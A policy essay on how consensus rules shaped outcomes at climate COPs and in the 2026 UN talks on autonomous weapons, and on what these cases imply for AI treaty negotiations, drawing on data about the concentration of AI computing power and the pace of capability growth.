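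The Doha dispute concerned an amendment setting new emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol. Russia and its two allies objected to limits on their use of surplus emission allowances from the first round of targets. The conference president, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah of Qatar, ignored Russia's request to speak and gavelled the amendment through. He later said he had taken a majority decision, and that more discussion would have been like "opening Pandora's box". Christiana Figueres, then head of the climate secretariat, argued that everyone had heard Russia's objection, but that accepting it would have meant changing the text and losing the agreement.

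Al-Attiyah could have called the three-quarters vote that the Kyoto Protocol allows on amendments. He would probably have won it, and Russia would have lost under a rule it had accepted. Because he held no vote, Russia could complain about the procedure as well as the result, and it did so in Bonn the following June.

In Belém, the conference president, André Corrêa do Lago, adopted the main texts in quick succession, with little visible pause for objections. One set indicators for measuring progress on adaptation. Experts had spent two years developing a list of indicators, but the presidency's text contained 59 new ones, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *UN Climate Change Conference* (2025). Grupo Sur, a South American bloc, had rejected the text the day before, so the presidency knew it was contentious.

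Panama complained that the chair had ignored its raised nameplate and point of order, but said it would not hold up the decision. Uruguay, also speaking for Argentina, Ecuador and Paraguay, said there had been no consensus. Colombia objected to a separate decision on cutting emissions unless it mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels.

Corrêa do Lago suspended the meeting for more than an hour. When he returned, he apologised, said nobody had told him about the points of order, and announced that the decisions stood. According to The Global Observatory, the organisers feared that reversing them would encourage parties to challenge decisions from earlier COPs. India, for example, had complained in Baku in 2024 that the chair ignored its request to speak before adopting a new finance goal. Each time a chair passes over an objection, it becomes harder for chairs to admit that a later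 objection should have counted.

The dispute may also have harmed later talks. *Bonn climate talks* (Gabbatiss and Lempriere, 2026) describes "gridlock" at the next session, in June 2026, where many diplomats lamented that trust in the process had weakened. Disputes over finance and wider geopolitical tensions also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the dispute in Belém.

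Murat Kurum opened the last debate in Antalya by telling delegates that nobody had got everything they wanted and that this was part of consensus. After the objections, he concluded that there was "no agreement on this text" and that it had not been adopted, as quoted in Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026). Accounts differ on whether he or the vice-president from Azerbaijan was presiding by then, but whoever was in the chair treated the objections as decisive.

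### Does an objector's power matter more than the count?

The number of objectors explains most of these rulings. Presidents overruled one objector in Cancún and three in Doha, while more than 30 prevailed in Antalya. But about six prevailed in Copenhagen and a similar number failed in Belém, so no fixed threshold fits all five rulings.

An objector's power explains less about whether its objection succeeds. The EU's success and Bolivia's failure fit that explanation, but Copenhagen and Doha contradict it, because Russia was overruled at Doha while Tuvalu and Sudan, which are far less powerful, were not overruled at Copenhagen.

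However, powerful states may not need to object in plenary. A president who knows that one of them will block a text usually changes it first or does not present it. In Paris, Fabius dealt with two unhappy countries on the same evening. The United States got the "should" it wanted before the text was adopted, while Nicaragua had to wait until after the gavel to object. Oil exporters had also kept fossil fuels out of the Antalya pact before its final plenary began. Power therefore probably matters more than the number of objectors while a text is being written, but it is a poor guide to what happens once objections are public.

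It may also matter whether other states need the objector's cooperation. Russia had already refused to take on a target for Kyoto's second round, so the amendment could work without Russia. A climate pact rejected by the EU would have been worth much less, because poorer countries expected European money. But this does not explain Copenhagen either, because the accord's main supporters did not need the states that stopped it.

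The explanation that best fits these cases is that presidents overrule objectors when they expect the rest of the room to support them. Espinosa had that support in Cancún, but Rasmussen lacked it because many delegations outside the drafting group were angry about how the accord had come about. In Belém, the president learned the full extent of the opposition only after he had gavelled his decisions through, when they were hard to reverse. This rule is of little use for prediction because nobody measures the room's support beforehand, and it is easy to infer that support afterwards from what the president did.

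### Asking parties to stand aside

Rietig and colleagues studied this problem by analysing UN climate texts, reviewing the literature on international law and group facilitation, and drawing on their observation of the talks from 2009 to 2022. Their list of COPs observed includes Copenhagen and Paris but not Cancún or Doha, for which they cite published accounts.

Rietig and colleagues found that chairs usually treat any spoken opposition as a veto, even on small procedural matters. At a meeting in Bonn in June 2019, for instance, a co-facilitator suggested moving a stalled discussion into a smaller group without observers. When one negotiator objected, the co-facilitator dropped the idea without asking why or seeking other views. Rietig and colleagues call this approach "unanimity", although it does not require every party to actively agree. They contrast it with rarer cases where a president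 overrules an objector on a major decision. Parties therefore often deadlock over small matters and cannot predict when a president will overrule an objection to a major decision.

Under one proposal, chairs would make standing aside a routine part of decision-making. When one or a few parties oppose a text that has broad support, the chair would first ask them whether the others have heard, understood and considered their views. A party that answered no could explain what the others had missed. If it answered yes, the chair would ask whether it was willing to state its concerns for the record and let the decision pass. Parties would keep formal objections for texts that threatened the convention's purpose or the integrity of its process. Chairs could start doing this immediately, without a change to the rules.

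The question would help most with the ordinary objections that now hold up meetings. A delegate instructed to oppose a text may welcome a respectable way to do so without blocking it. The question would also have helped in Belém, where Panama disliked the decision but was willing to let it pass.

It would help less in the hardest cases. Rietig and colleagues accept that no interpretation can stop a party determined to obstruct. The high standard for objections would not exclude every lone objector either. Bolivia opposed the Cancún Agreements because it thought them too weak to deal with climate change, which is an objection about the convention's purpose. If Bolivia had refused to stand aside, Espinosa would still have had to choose between accepting a veto and overruling it. The EU could have defended its position in Antalya on the same grounds.

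### The case for and against discretion

The best argument for letting chairs decide is that it allows a large majority to act. Rietig and colleagues believe that a second failure in Cancún, so soon after Copenhagen, would have irreparably damaged the climate talks and might have ended them. Nobody can test that claim, but the relief in the hall suggests that many delegates shared the fear. Discretion may also help even when a chair never uses it, because a holdout that cannot be sure of its veto has more reason to compromise.

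The main complaint against the chair's discretion is that governments do not know in advance whether an objection will count. Small delegations have the most to lose, because a large bloc can usually get its concerns into the draft, while a small country may only be able to object on the last night. Discretion sometimes helps weaker countries, as when Al-Attiyah overruled Russia to save an amendment that many vulnerable countries wanted. But a three-quarters vote could also have saved the amendment, with less room for favouritism.

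The president may also be biased. Presidents nearly always come from the host country, which gains prestige from a successful summit. Even a president who wants an agreement of some kind and doesn't prefer either side's version will find it easiest to satisfy the states most likely to block one and overrule those least able to retaliate. The host may also care about what the agreement says. Draft rule 22 forbids presidents to act as their country's representative while presiding, but their country's interests can still influence them.

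Overruling a party also damages trust. Supporters of the Doha ruling could say that the damage was acceptable, because the parties lost two weeks of one body's work and kept the amendment. But the complaints about Belém came from countries that usually support stronger climate action. AILAC, a group of Latin American countries, insisted in the closing session that chairs must no longer gavel through items without agreement. A president can probably overrule a lone objector occasionally, after listening to everyone, but the practice becomes less acceptable with repetition.

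### What this means for AI hosts and chairs

Nobody has to rule that consensus exists at an AI summit, because each government chooses whether to sign the declaration. The host, like a COP president, still influences the result by deciding whom to consult, what goes into the draft and when others see it. Many potential hosts have national AI companies to promote or want to attract investment from foreign ones, so they may prefer a declaration about innovation to one that would constrain those companies. If hosts published drafts early and explained major deletions, other governments could more easily notice whether this preference had shaped the text.

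An AI treaty body that decided by consensus would face the climate talks' problem more directly. Its founders should define an objection in the rules, for example as a party's explicit statement, before the gavel falls, that it opposes adoption. The rules should also require the chair to ask when a party's meaning is unclear. An electronic list of requests to speak, visible to the whole room, would make it harder for a chair to overlook or ignore a raised nameplate.

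The rules should also define what standing aside means. Suppose the body adopts a duty to report serious AI accidents within thirty days, and two states stand aside. The official record should name them and give their reasons, and the rules should make clear whether they must report their own accidents. If they must, standing aside only expresses disagreement. Exempting them may make more states willing to stand aside, but the duty will then cover fewer accidents.

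A party should be able to appeal against a ruling that consensus exists, and the decision should not take effect until someone other than the chair has heard the appeal. The appeal should cover only whether a party made a valid objection in time. If a simple majority could dismiss an objection because it disliked the reasons, the body would in effect decide by majority vote, and states that joined because they were promised consensus would have good reason to feel cheated.

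## Consensus in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that limits weapons which cause excessive suffering or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. It has 128 parties, and its detailed rules are in five protocols on weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Many governments want a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without human action, but any party can block it, as WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026) explains.

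Nearly all the main military powers take part in these talks, which have run for more than a decade. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, Magnus Løvold (2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, so his accounts need checking against others where possible.

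### Preparing a text, 2014 to 2026

The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then created a Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they gave the group three years to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could become part of a treaty or a voluntary code.

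By the end of 2025 the experts had provisionally agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines it as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. The experts attached a condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Negotiators often work this way because it lets them trade one paragraph for another, but it also lets a state reopen a settled paragraph on the last day.

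By September 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of this work, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On the last day of the September session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that opposition from the United States and Russia might prevent any agreement. The group adopted a report that day, but it was weaker than many members wanted.

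The experts agreed that states should keep these weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible. They also agreed that nobody can transfer responsibility for an attack to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that this mostly confirmed general principles of existing law. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second ban had wide support but was dropped from the final report, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

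### A blocked agenda

The parties review the convention every five years, and a review conference can launch negotiations on a new protocol. The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia immediately blocked the agenda, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

Russia objected to the conduct of the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and in recent years has used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. A Russian delegate said the EU had abused its status to "politicise the discussion". Russia wanted all observers, including civil society groups, to speak in a single slot at the end of the day. Under its proposal, the whole slot would have to end if any party complained that an observer was being political.

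Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany objected that it would let one delegation take over the president's powers. The United States also disliked the conditions, although it, like Russia, opposed a treaty. Two smaller CCW meetings had ended the previous week without adopting agendas because of the same dispute.

In the climate talks, one body lost two weeks of work in Bonn in 2013 because of a blocked agenda. The Geneva delegations avoided that by negotiating informally from Tuesday, in sessions closed to the public. They never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they adopted a decision on autonomous weapons at the end of the week. A blocked agenda is therefore less damaging when everyone, including the objector, is willing to keep talking in another format.

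Meeting behind closed doors made it harder to establish who was responsible for the result. 日本時事新聞, which worked from the final document published by the UN's disarmament office, reports that the document does not name the objectors or give their reasons. The evidence on who rejected which words comes mainly from what diplomats told journalists and campaigners.

### What the parties wanted

Four options are worth comparing, the last of which is the one that the conference adopted.

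| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair-designate of the committee handling the subject | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
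| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Schialer published his proposal on 23 October and began closed consultations five days later (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The proposal called for the protocol the seven countries wanted but allowed an extra year to write it.

Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A Swissinfo report reproduced by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also puts the figure at nearly 100, though it may rest on the same count. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they made up 77 per cent of its membership, enough to win a last-resort vote under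 a two-thirds or even a three-quarters rule. Some might have taken a different position in a vote that had consequences. Even so, the majority's position was much clearer than in Antalya, where nobody can say which side would have won a vote.

In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

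Any protocol the CCW adopted would stay in force unless the parties agreed by consensus to change it. A badly drafted definition could therefore last for years because one party liked the loophole. But a voluntary document is easier to revise only if the states using it want to improve it, and in the meantime they have no legal duty to comply with it.

Russia has maintained for years that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The only explanation of its position on the mandate to emerge from the closed sessions was procedural. The head of its delegation reportedly told others that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. That may have been true, but it is also useful for a negotiator to say, because other delegates cannot persuade officials who are not in the room.

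### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account of the drafts that appeared on the screen in the last two days:

- By Thursday evening, the working parts of the proposal for a protocol were in square brackets. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
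- On Friday afternoon, a new draft suggested negotiating a "framework protocol". It would mainly specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate". Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- During Friday night this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol". The presumption then disappeared as well.
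- At about 2 am on Saturday, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3.30 am, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Diplomats came out to announce the compromise at 4.30 am, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

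The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that some countries, which he did not name, had opposed "negotiate" and finally accepted "elaborate", according to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026). Swissinfo lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. The claim that Russia alone rejected the 2 am wording depends on Løvold's sources, so it is less certain than the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate".

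The majority made most of its concessions before Russia's last objection. By 2 am its text no longer promised a treaty, although a clear majority had supported the proposal for a protocol at the start of the week. The experts' mandate was about to run out, and the group would have had no further task if the conference had adopted nothing. This helps to explain the concessions, since supporters of a treaty may have preferred a weak mandate to none. The United States and Russia also had some reason to avoid a complete failure, since it would have encouraged the others to negotiate elsewhere.

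A compromise of this kind had been circulating since Monday evening, when the Swiss diplomat Reto Wollenmann showed his Peruvian colleague a paragraph on his phone at a reception and then approached the American and Russian representatives. According to WOZ, his text would have opened the way to negotiations but let states decide later whether the result would be legally or politically binding. The final decision also left that question for later, but it did not open the way to negotiations.

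The choice of verb probably matters less than the lack of a commitment to a treaty. In 2009 the General Assembly called a conference to "elaborate" a legally binding instrument on the arms trade, and in 2019 it used the same verb for a convention on cybercrime, which Russia had proposed. Both efforts produced treaties, but in both cases governments had already agreed that the result would be binding.

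### The mandate and what it leaves undecided

The experts must now write, by consensus, an instrument specifying how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and what states should do to implement it. They will also consider whether that law needs further development. They will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028, when they must report to the yearly meeting of the parties.

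This takes them one step beyond the 2023 mandate, under which they only collected elements. Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed it as a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, as quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

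The parties have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding or whether it will ban any weapon outright. The experts are to recommend a legal form in their 2028 report, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a protocol. Thöni said the coming discussions would have to establish which weapons existing law already forbids and which ones states may keep subject to regulation.

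A state that opposes binding rules will have several chances to stop them. It can object to a paragraph in the experts' text, to their recommendation on its legal form, or to the protocol itself when the parties meet. The 2028 deadline is for the experts' report, which could recommend nothing more than further work.

Consensus is a strict requirement for rules that would bind only the parties that separately accept them. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, for example, had 111 parties in May 2026, so 17 members of the convention were not bound by it. Russia or the United States could let the others adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and then decline to join, but consensus also allows any state to block the protocol for everyone.

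The laser protocol also shows that this forum can ban a weapon by consensus. Its parties agreed to the ban before any army had used blinding lasers in battle, when few generals would have minded giving them up. Armies already use AI to select targets, and some drones can attack without a human choosing the target, so the parties have missed the easiest time to agree on a ban on autonomous weapons.

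### Taking a blocked text to a vote

Supporters of a treaty can negotiate one without the CCW's approval. They can ask the General Assembly, where states decide by vote, to adopt a text or convene a conference with its own rules. They can also organise a conference themselves.

Governments have rarely moved climate negotiations to an outside forum, although the General Assembly set up the committee that negotiated the climate convention. Much of a COP's work is running existing treaties and their funds, which an outside conference has no power to do. Its members would also have to find new money. A weapons ban needs less administration and can stand as a separate treaty.

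The Arms Trade Treaty is the clearest precedent for reviving a blocked text. In 2009 the General Assembly agreed to hold a conference on the treaty, which would set conditions on exports of conventional weapons. The United States had made consensus a condition of its support, and the conference had to work by that rule. It ended in July 2012 without a treaty after the United States, Russia and others asked for more time.

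The Assembly called a final conference for March 2013, again under the consensus rule, but asked the conference's president to report back as soon as it ended. On the last day, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the treaty text. Syria complained that it did not ban arms supplies to rebel groups, while Iran and North Korea thought it favoured exporting countries over importers. Mexico suggested adopting the treaty anyway, because the UN had no definition of consensus. Russia called that a manipulation. The conference's president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, accepted that there was no consensus.

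Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later, on 2 April, by 154 votes to 3 with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force in December 2014. This was cleaner than overruling the three objectors, as presidents had done with objectors at some COPs, because the conference kept to its consensus rule and the objectors were outvoted under the Assembly's ordinary voting rules, which they had accepted when they joined the UN.

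The treaty went to a vote in the General Assembly only after years in which every major exporter had been able to demand changes. The United States, for instance, had secured weaker rules for ammunition. A text that goes to a vote at the last moment therefore keeps the concessions that negotiators made when they still needed every state's agreement. The three states that blocked the treaty were also fairly isolated. Russia, China and India abstained in the Assembly, but the United States voted in favour.

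The opponents on autonomous weapons include the United States and Russia. No treaty is ready for adoption, so the General Assembly would first have to start a negotiation.

### How the Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons

The latest vote took place on 29 October 2026 in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. The committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to adopt a draft resolution urging the CCW's parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

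The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities since December 2023, when it adopted the first by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later the vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The most important change came in 2025, when the United States, which had voted for the first resolution, joined the opponents.

The October resolution urged states to negotiate within the CCW, so some of the 163 states that voted for it may oppose negotiating elsewhere. Japan, for example, told the UN in 2024 that it strongly supported continuing the talks there, and that it wanted effective rules more than legally binding ones. The campaigners' count of 98 states is a better starting point for estimating support for a separate treaty, though some of those states may be unwilling to proceed without the United States.

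### Landmines and cluster munitions

Campaigners have twice won a ban on a weapon after taking the issue outside the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not prohibit anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a complete ban. The states that wanted a ban wrote the treaty among themselves and finished it at a conference in Oslo in September 1997.

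The Oslo rules allowed states to adopt the treaty by a two-thirds vote. The United States made several demands, including an exception for the mines protecting South Korea. The other states refused, and the United States decided not to join. The others adopted the treaty without needing a vote, and 122 states signed it that December. The possibility of a vote probably helped, because it meant the United States could not hold up the text until it got its exception.

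Something similar happened with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. States at the CCW's 2006 review conference did not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway started a separate process, which led to a treaty that 107 states adopted in Dublin in May 2008.

The CCW then continued to negotiate on cluster munitions, but the ban's supporters no longer had to rely on it. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China were among those willing to accept a weaker protocol that would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states blocked it, arguing that it would legitimise the newer ones. As in Antalya fifteen years later, ambitious states used their veto against what they considered a retreat. They had less to lose because they already had their own treaty, but their refusal also meant that the largest owners of these weapons accepted no new limits.

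Løvold reports that, just before the 2026 conference, Norwegian Red Cross secretary-general Grete Herlofson urged Norway and other governments to prepare a parallel process on autonomous weapons, modelled on these two treaties.

### Whether a treaty needs the military powers

Sceptics doubt such a treaty would achieve much. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are among the states most able to build autonomous weapons, and none of them supported the October resolution. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol they stayed out of would restrict Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. A treaty might put its members at a disadvantage if autonomous weapons prove as useful in battle as their developers hope.

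Supporters reply that a treaty can create a norm that affects countries outside it, and that some of those countries later join. There is evidence for both claims. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped after the Ottawa ban, and the United States, which never joined, used hardly any in the treaty's first two decades. China abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but joined in 2020. Opponents also argued over the wording until four in the morning, which suggests that they expect a treaty to matter even if they could ignore it.

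But outsiders can also move away from a treaty. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, never ratified it and announced in 2019 that it no longer intended to. It sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Russia has used mines on a huge scale there. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the mine ban after accepting it for years, because they feared that Russia would attack them and use mines, and they thought they might need mines themselves.

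This is a serious problem for a ban on autonomous weapons, whose military value is growing. A norm also depends on people noticing violations. Investigators can identify a landmine from its remains, but they may not be able to tell whether a drone's operator or its software chose the target.

A treaty among willing states could still stop their own forces from using autonomous weapons against people, and stop their companies from exporting such weapons or key components. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some autonomous weapons are already easy to buy or build, so export controls would be particularly useful against armed groups. Their effect would depend on which manufacturing countries joined. The treaty could not guarantee that the United States, Russia or China would accept the same limits, and that may be the deciding issue for a government that expects to fight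 one of them.

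## Where AI differs from climate change

After the failures in Antalya and Geneva, it is tempting to expect the same of any AI negotiation that works by consensus. The argument runs as follows:

1. In the climate talks, the consensus rule gave objectors leverage.
2. AI talks will have similar objectors.
3. A consensus rule would therefore have similar effects on AI talks.

The drafting of the Antalya pact supports the claim about leverage. But Petri and Karlas point to another source of bargaining power, a country's own emissions. China can demand concessions under any decision rule, because a climate treaty without it would miss almost 30 per cent of the world's emissions. Saudi Arabia is not among the six largest emitters, and other countries could cut most of the world's emissions without its help, so it depends much more on its veto.

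How much the climate lesson applies to AI therefore depends on whether a state that objects to AI rules can only veto them, or whether other states also need its cooperation.

### Emissions and computing power

AI development is far more concentrated than greenhouse gas emissions. The six largest emitters (China, the United States, India, the EU, Russia and Indonesia) accounted for 62 per cent of emissions in 2025, according to EU data in Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). Two countries together account for a larger share of AI development.

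| Measure | United States | China | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions, 2025 | 11.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 82% |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 of 95 | 30 of 95 | Up to 80 of 95 |

The computing figures come from *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, which used customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips ended up. China's share is the less certain of the two because of smuggling, which by Epoch AI's median estimate had supplied about a third of the country's computing power by the end of 2025. The model counts come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which counts a model twice if its authors worked in both countries. South Korea came third with five models. Poleg, a commentator who charts Epoch AI's data, says the United States and China account for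 nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

Without the United States, a climate treaty could still cover 89 per cent of emissions, but a treaty on AI computing could cover at most 28 per cent of the computing power. The climate record suggests that a last-resort vote would let the majority act without a holdout, but that lesson applies much less to AI when the holdout is the United States.

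The lesson is stronger for most other countries. A universal consensus rule would give a veto to well over a hundred states that develop no frontier models, and a treaty on training such models would lose little if one of them refused to join. This is one reason some people want a few AI powers to start without the others. Taiwan would also have no say in a UN body because it is not a UN member, even though one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

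Concentration matters less for rules about how people use AI. Stanford HAI found that the second most common way to release a notable model in 2025 was to publish its weights without restrictions. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and suitable hardware can run the model. A country with no AI industry can therefore still be a base for fraud or cyberattacks that use AI.

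### Total effort and weakest links

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts global problems by how the result depends on what each country does. The result can depend on the sum of all countries' efforts, the smallest effort, or the largest.

Suppose five states can each put up to 9 units of effort into a problem. Four put in 9 and the fifth puts in 1. If the result depends on the total effort, they achieve 37 out of a possible 45, or 82 per cent. If it depends on the smallest effort, they achieve 1 out of 9, or 11 per cent. If it depends only on the largest effort, the fifth state's low contribution makes no difference.

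Barrett has two further categories. Mutual restraint means countries agree not to do something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Coordination means they all benefit from doing something the same way. AI presents problems of all five kinds, though people can reasonably disagree about how to classify some of them.

| Kind of problem | Example outside AI | Example in AI | Effect of outvoting a holdout |
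|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Cutting emissions | Reducing the volume of AI-assisted fraud | The others still achieve most of the benefit |
| Weakest link | Eradicating smallpox | Keeping the weights of a dangerous model secret | Little, if the holdout can build such a model |
| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Inventing a reliable safety test and publishing it | One capable country can act without a vote |
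| Mutual restraint | Ending nuclear tests | Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions | Little, if the holdout is a rival power |
| Coordination | Technical standards | A common format for accident reports | Holdouts often join later because it suits them |

Climate change is mainly a problem of total effort, so a country that cuts its emissions by a tonne helps even if Saudi Arabia does nothing. Part of the benefit is lost when lower demand for oil in some countries reduces its price and encourages others to burn more.

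Preventing a catastrophe with AI may instead require restraint from every country whose companies could build a dangerous model. Suppose companies in five countries could train a model able to help someone make a dangerous virus. If four countries require their companies to guard the weights but the fifth lets a company publish them, people everywhere are exposed. Countries whose companies cannot train such a model do not yet pose this risk, but more of them will if training becomes cheaper.

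In such a case, the climate talks are a poor guide to how much voting would help. The fifth country has leverage under any decision rule, because the others need it to act and a vote cannot make it do so. They would have to persuade, pay or pressure it. Voting may still help them organise the payment. In 1966 the World Health Assembly narrowly voted to fund an intensified campaign against smallpox. The campaign then helped poorer countries find and contain their remaining cases.

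The lesson applies more directly to AI-assisted fraud, where each country's enforcement reduces the total amount of fraud and a majority of countries can do a lot without the others.

### Yearly meetings and doubling times

AI changes far more in a year than the problem climate negotiators return to each November. Global emissions, for example, rose by 0.9 per cent in 2025, according to Argus Media.

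One measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated for the evaluation organisation METR that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year.

Computing power gives a slower measure. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months.

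| Period | Doublings of the time horizon | Growth in the time horizon | Growth in new computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, between two COPs | 3.3 | 10 times | 2.5 times |
| Two years, roughly the time until the autonomous weapons experts must report | 6.7 | 100 times | 6 times |
| Three years, a typical treaty negotiation | 10 | About 1,000 times | 16 times |

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models can complete tasks that take people up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, models would complete tasks that take about seven working weeks by the next COP, and almost 14 working years by the end of a three-year negotiation. This is only an extrapolation, and there are several reasons for caution.

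The estimated pace of growth in AI time horizons looks fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. With that margin, time horizons would grow by between about 550 and 2,200 times during a three-year negotiation. The estimates of the horizons were less reliable, and the doubling time could still be affected by one possible bias, that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks.

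A doubling of an AI system's time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The most serious doubt is whether test results reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's measure with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as that at Google. Naam also finds that, between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations.

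Naam's figures are a good reason not to plan around models that can do 14 years of work, but they are a much weaker reason to think yearly meetings could keep up with AI. Even if AI capabilities grew only as fast as new computing capacity, they would grow 16-fold during a three-year negotiation.

The climate talks' lesson about delay matters more for AI because AI changes faster. A climate proposal that the parties postpone for a year under draft rule 16 is usually still relevant when it returns. An AI rule that covers models above a certain size, or lists the abilities that count as dangerous, might need rewriting after the same delay. The outcome without agreement also gets worse for those who want regulation, because existing rules cover less and less of what AI can do.

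But voting would remove only part of the delay. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*). The parties spent those eight years waiting for enough governments to ratify it, and a vote at the COP could not have sped that up. Cihon and colleagues also compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut, though it also dealt with many other subjects. An AI treaty that needs a hundred ratifications would be slow under any voting rule, unless its members gave some body the power to act in an emergency.

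### Objectors who build the technology

Most of the oil exporters that opposed a voting rule in the 1990s were not among the countries whose emissions mattered most. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted to keep other countries from cutting their oil use. Russia is an exception, because it is a major oil exporter and also produces 4.8 per cent of the world's emissions. The United States, the second-largest emitter, is another exception, and it wanted a veto over decisions about money.

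In AI, the likely objectors include the states that build the systems. The United States helped weaken the mandate on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and it has most of the world's AI computing power. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate. Many Americans fear that more regulation would help Chinese firms, and China would rather write global rules than sign Western-led ones.

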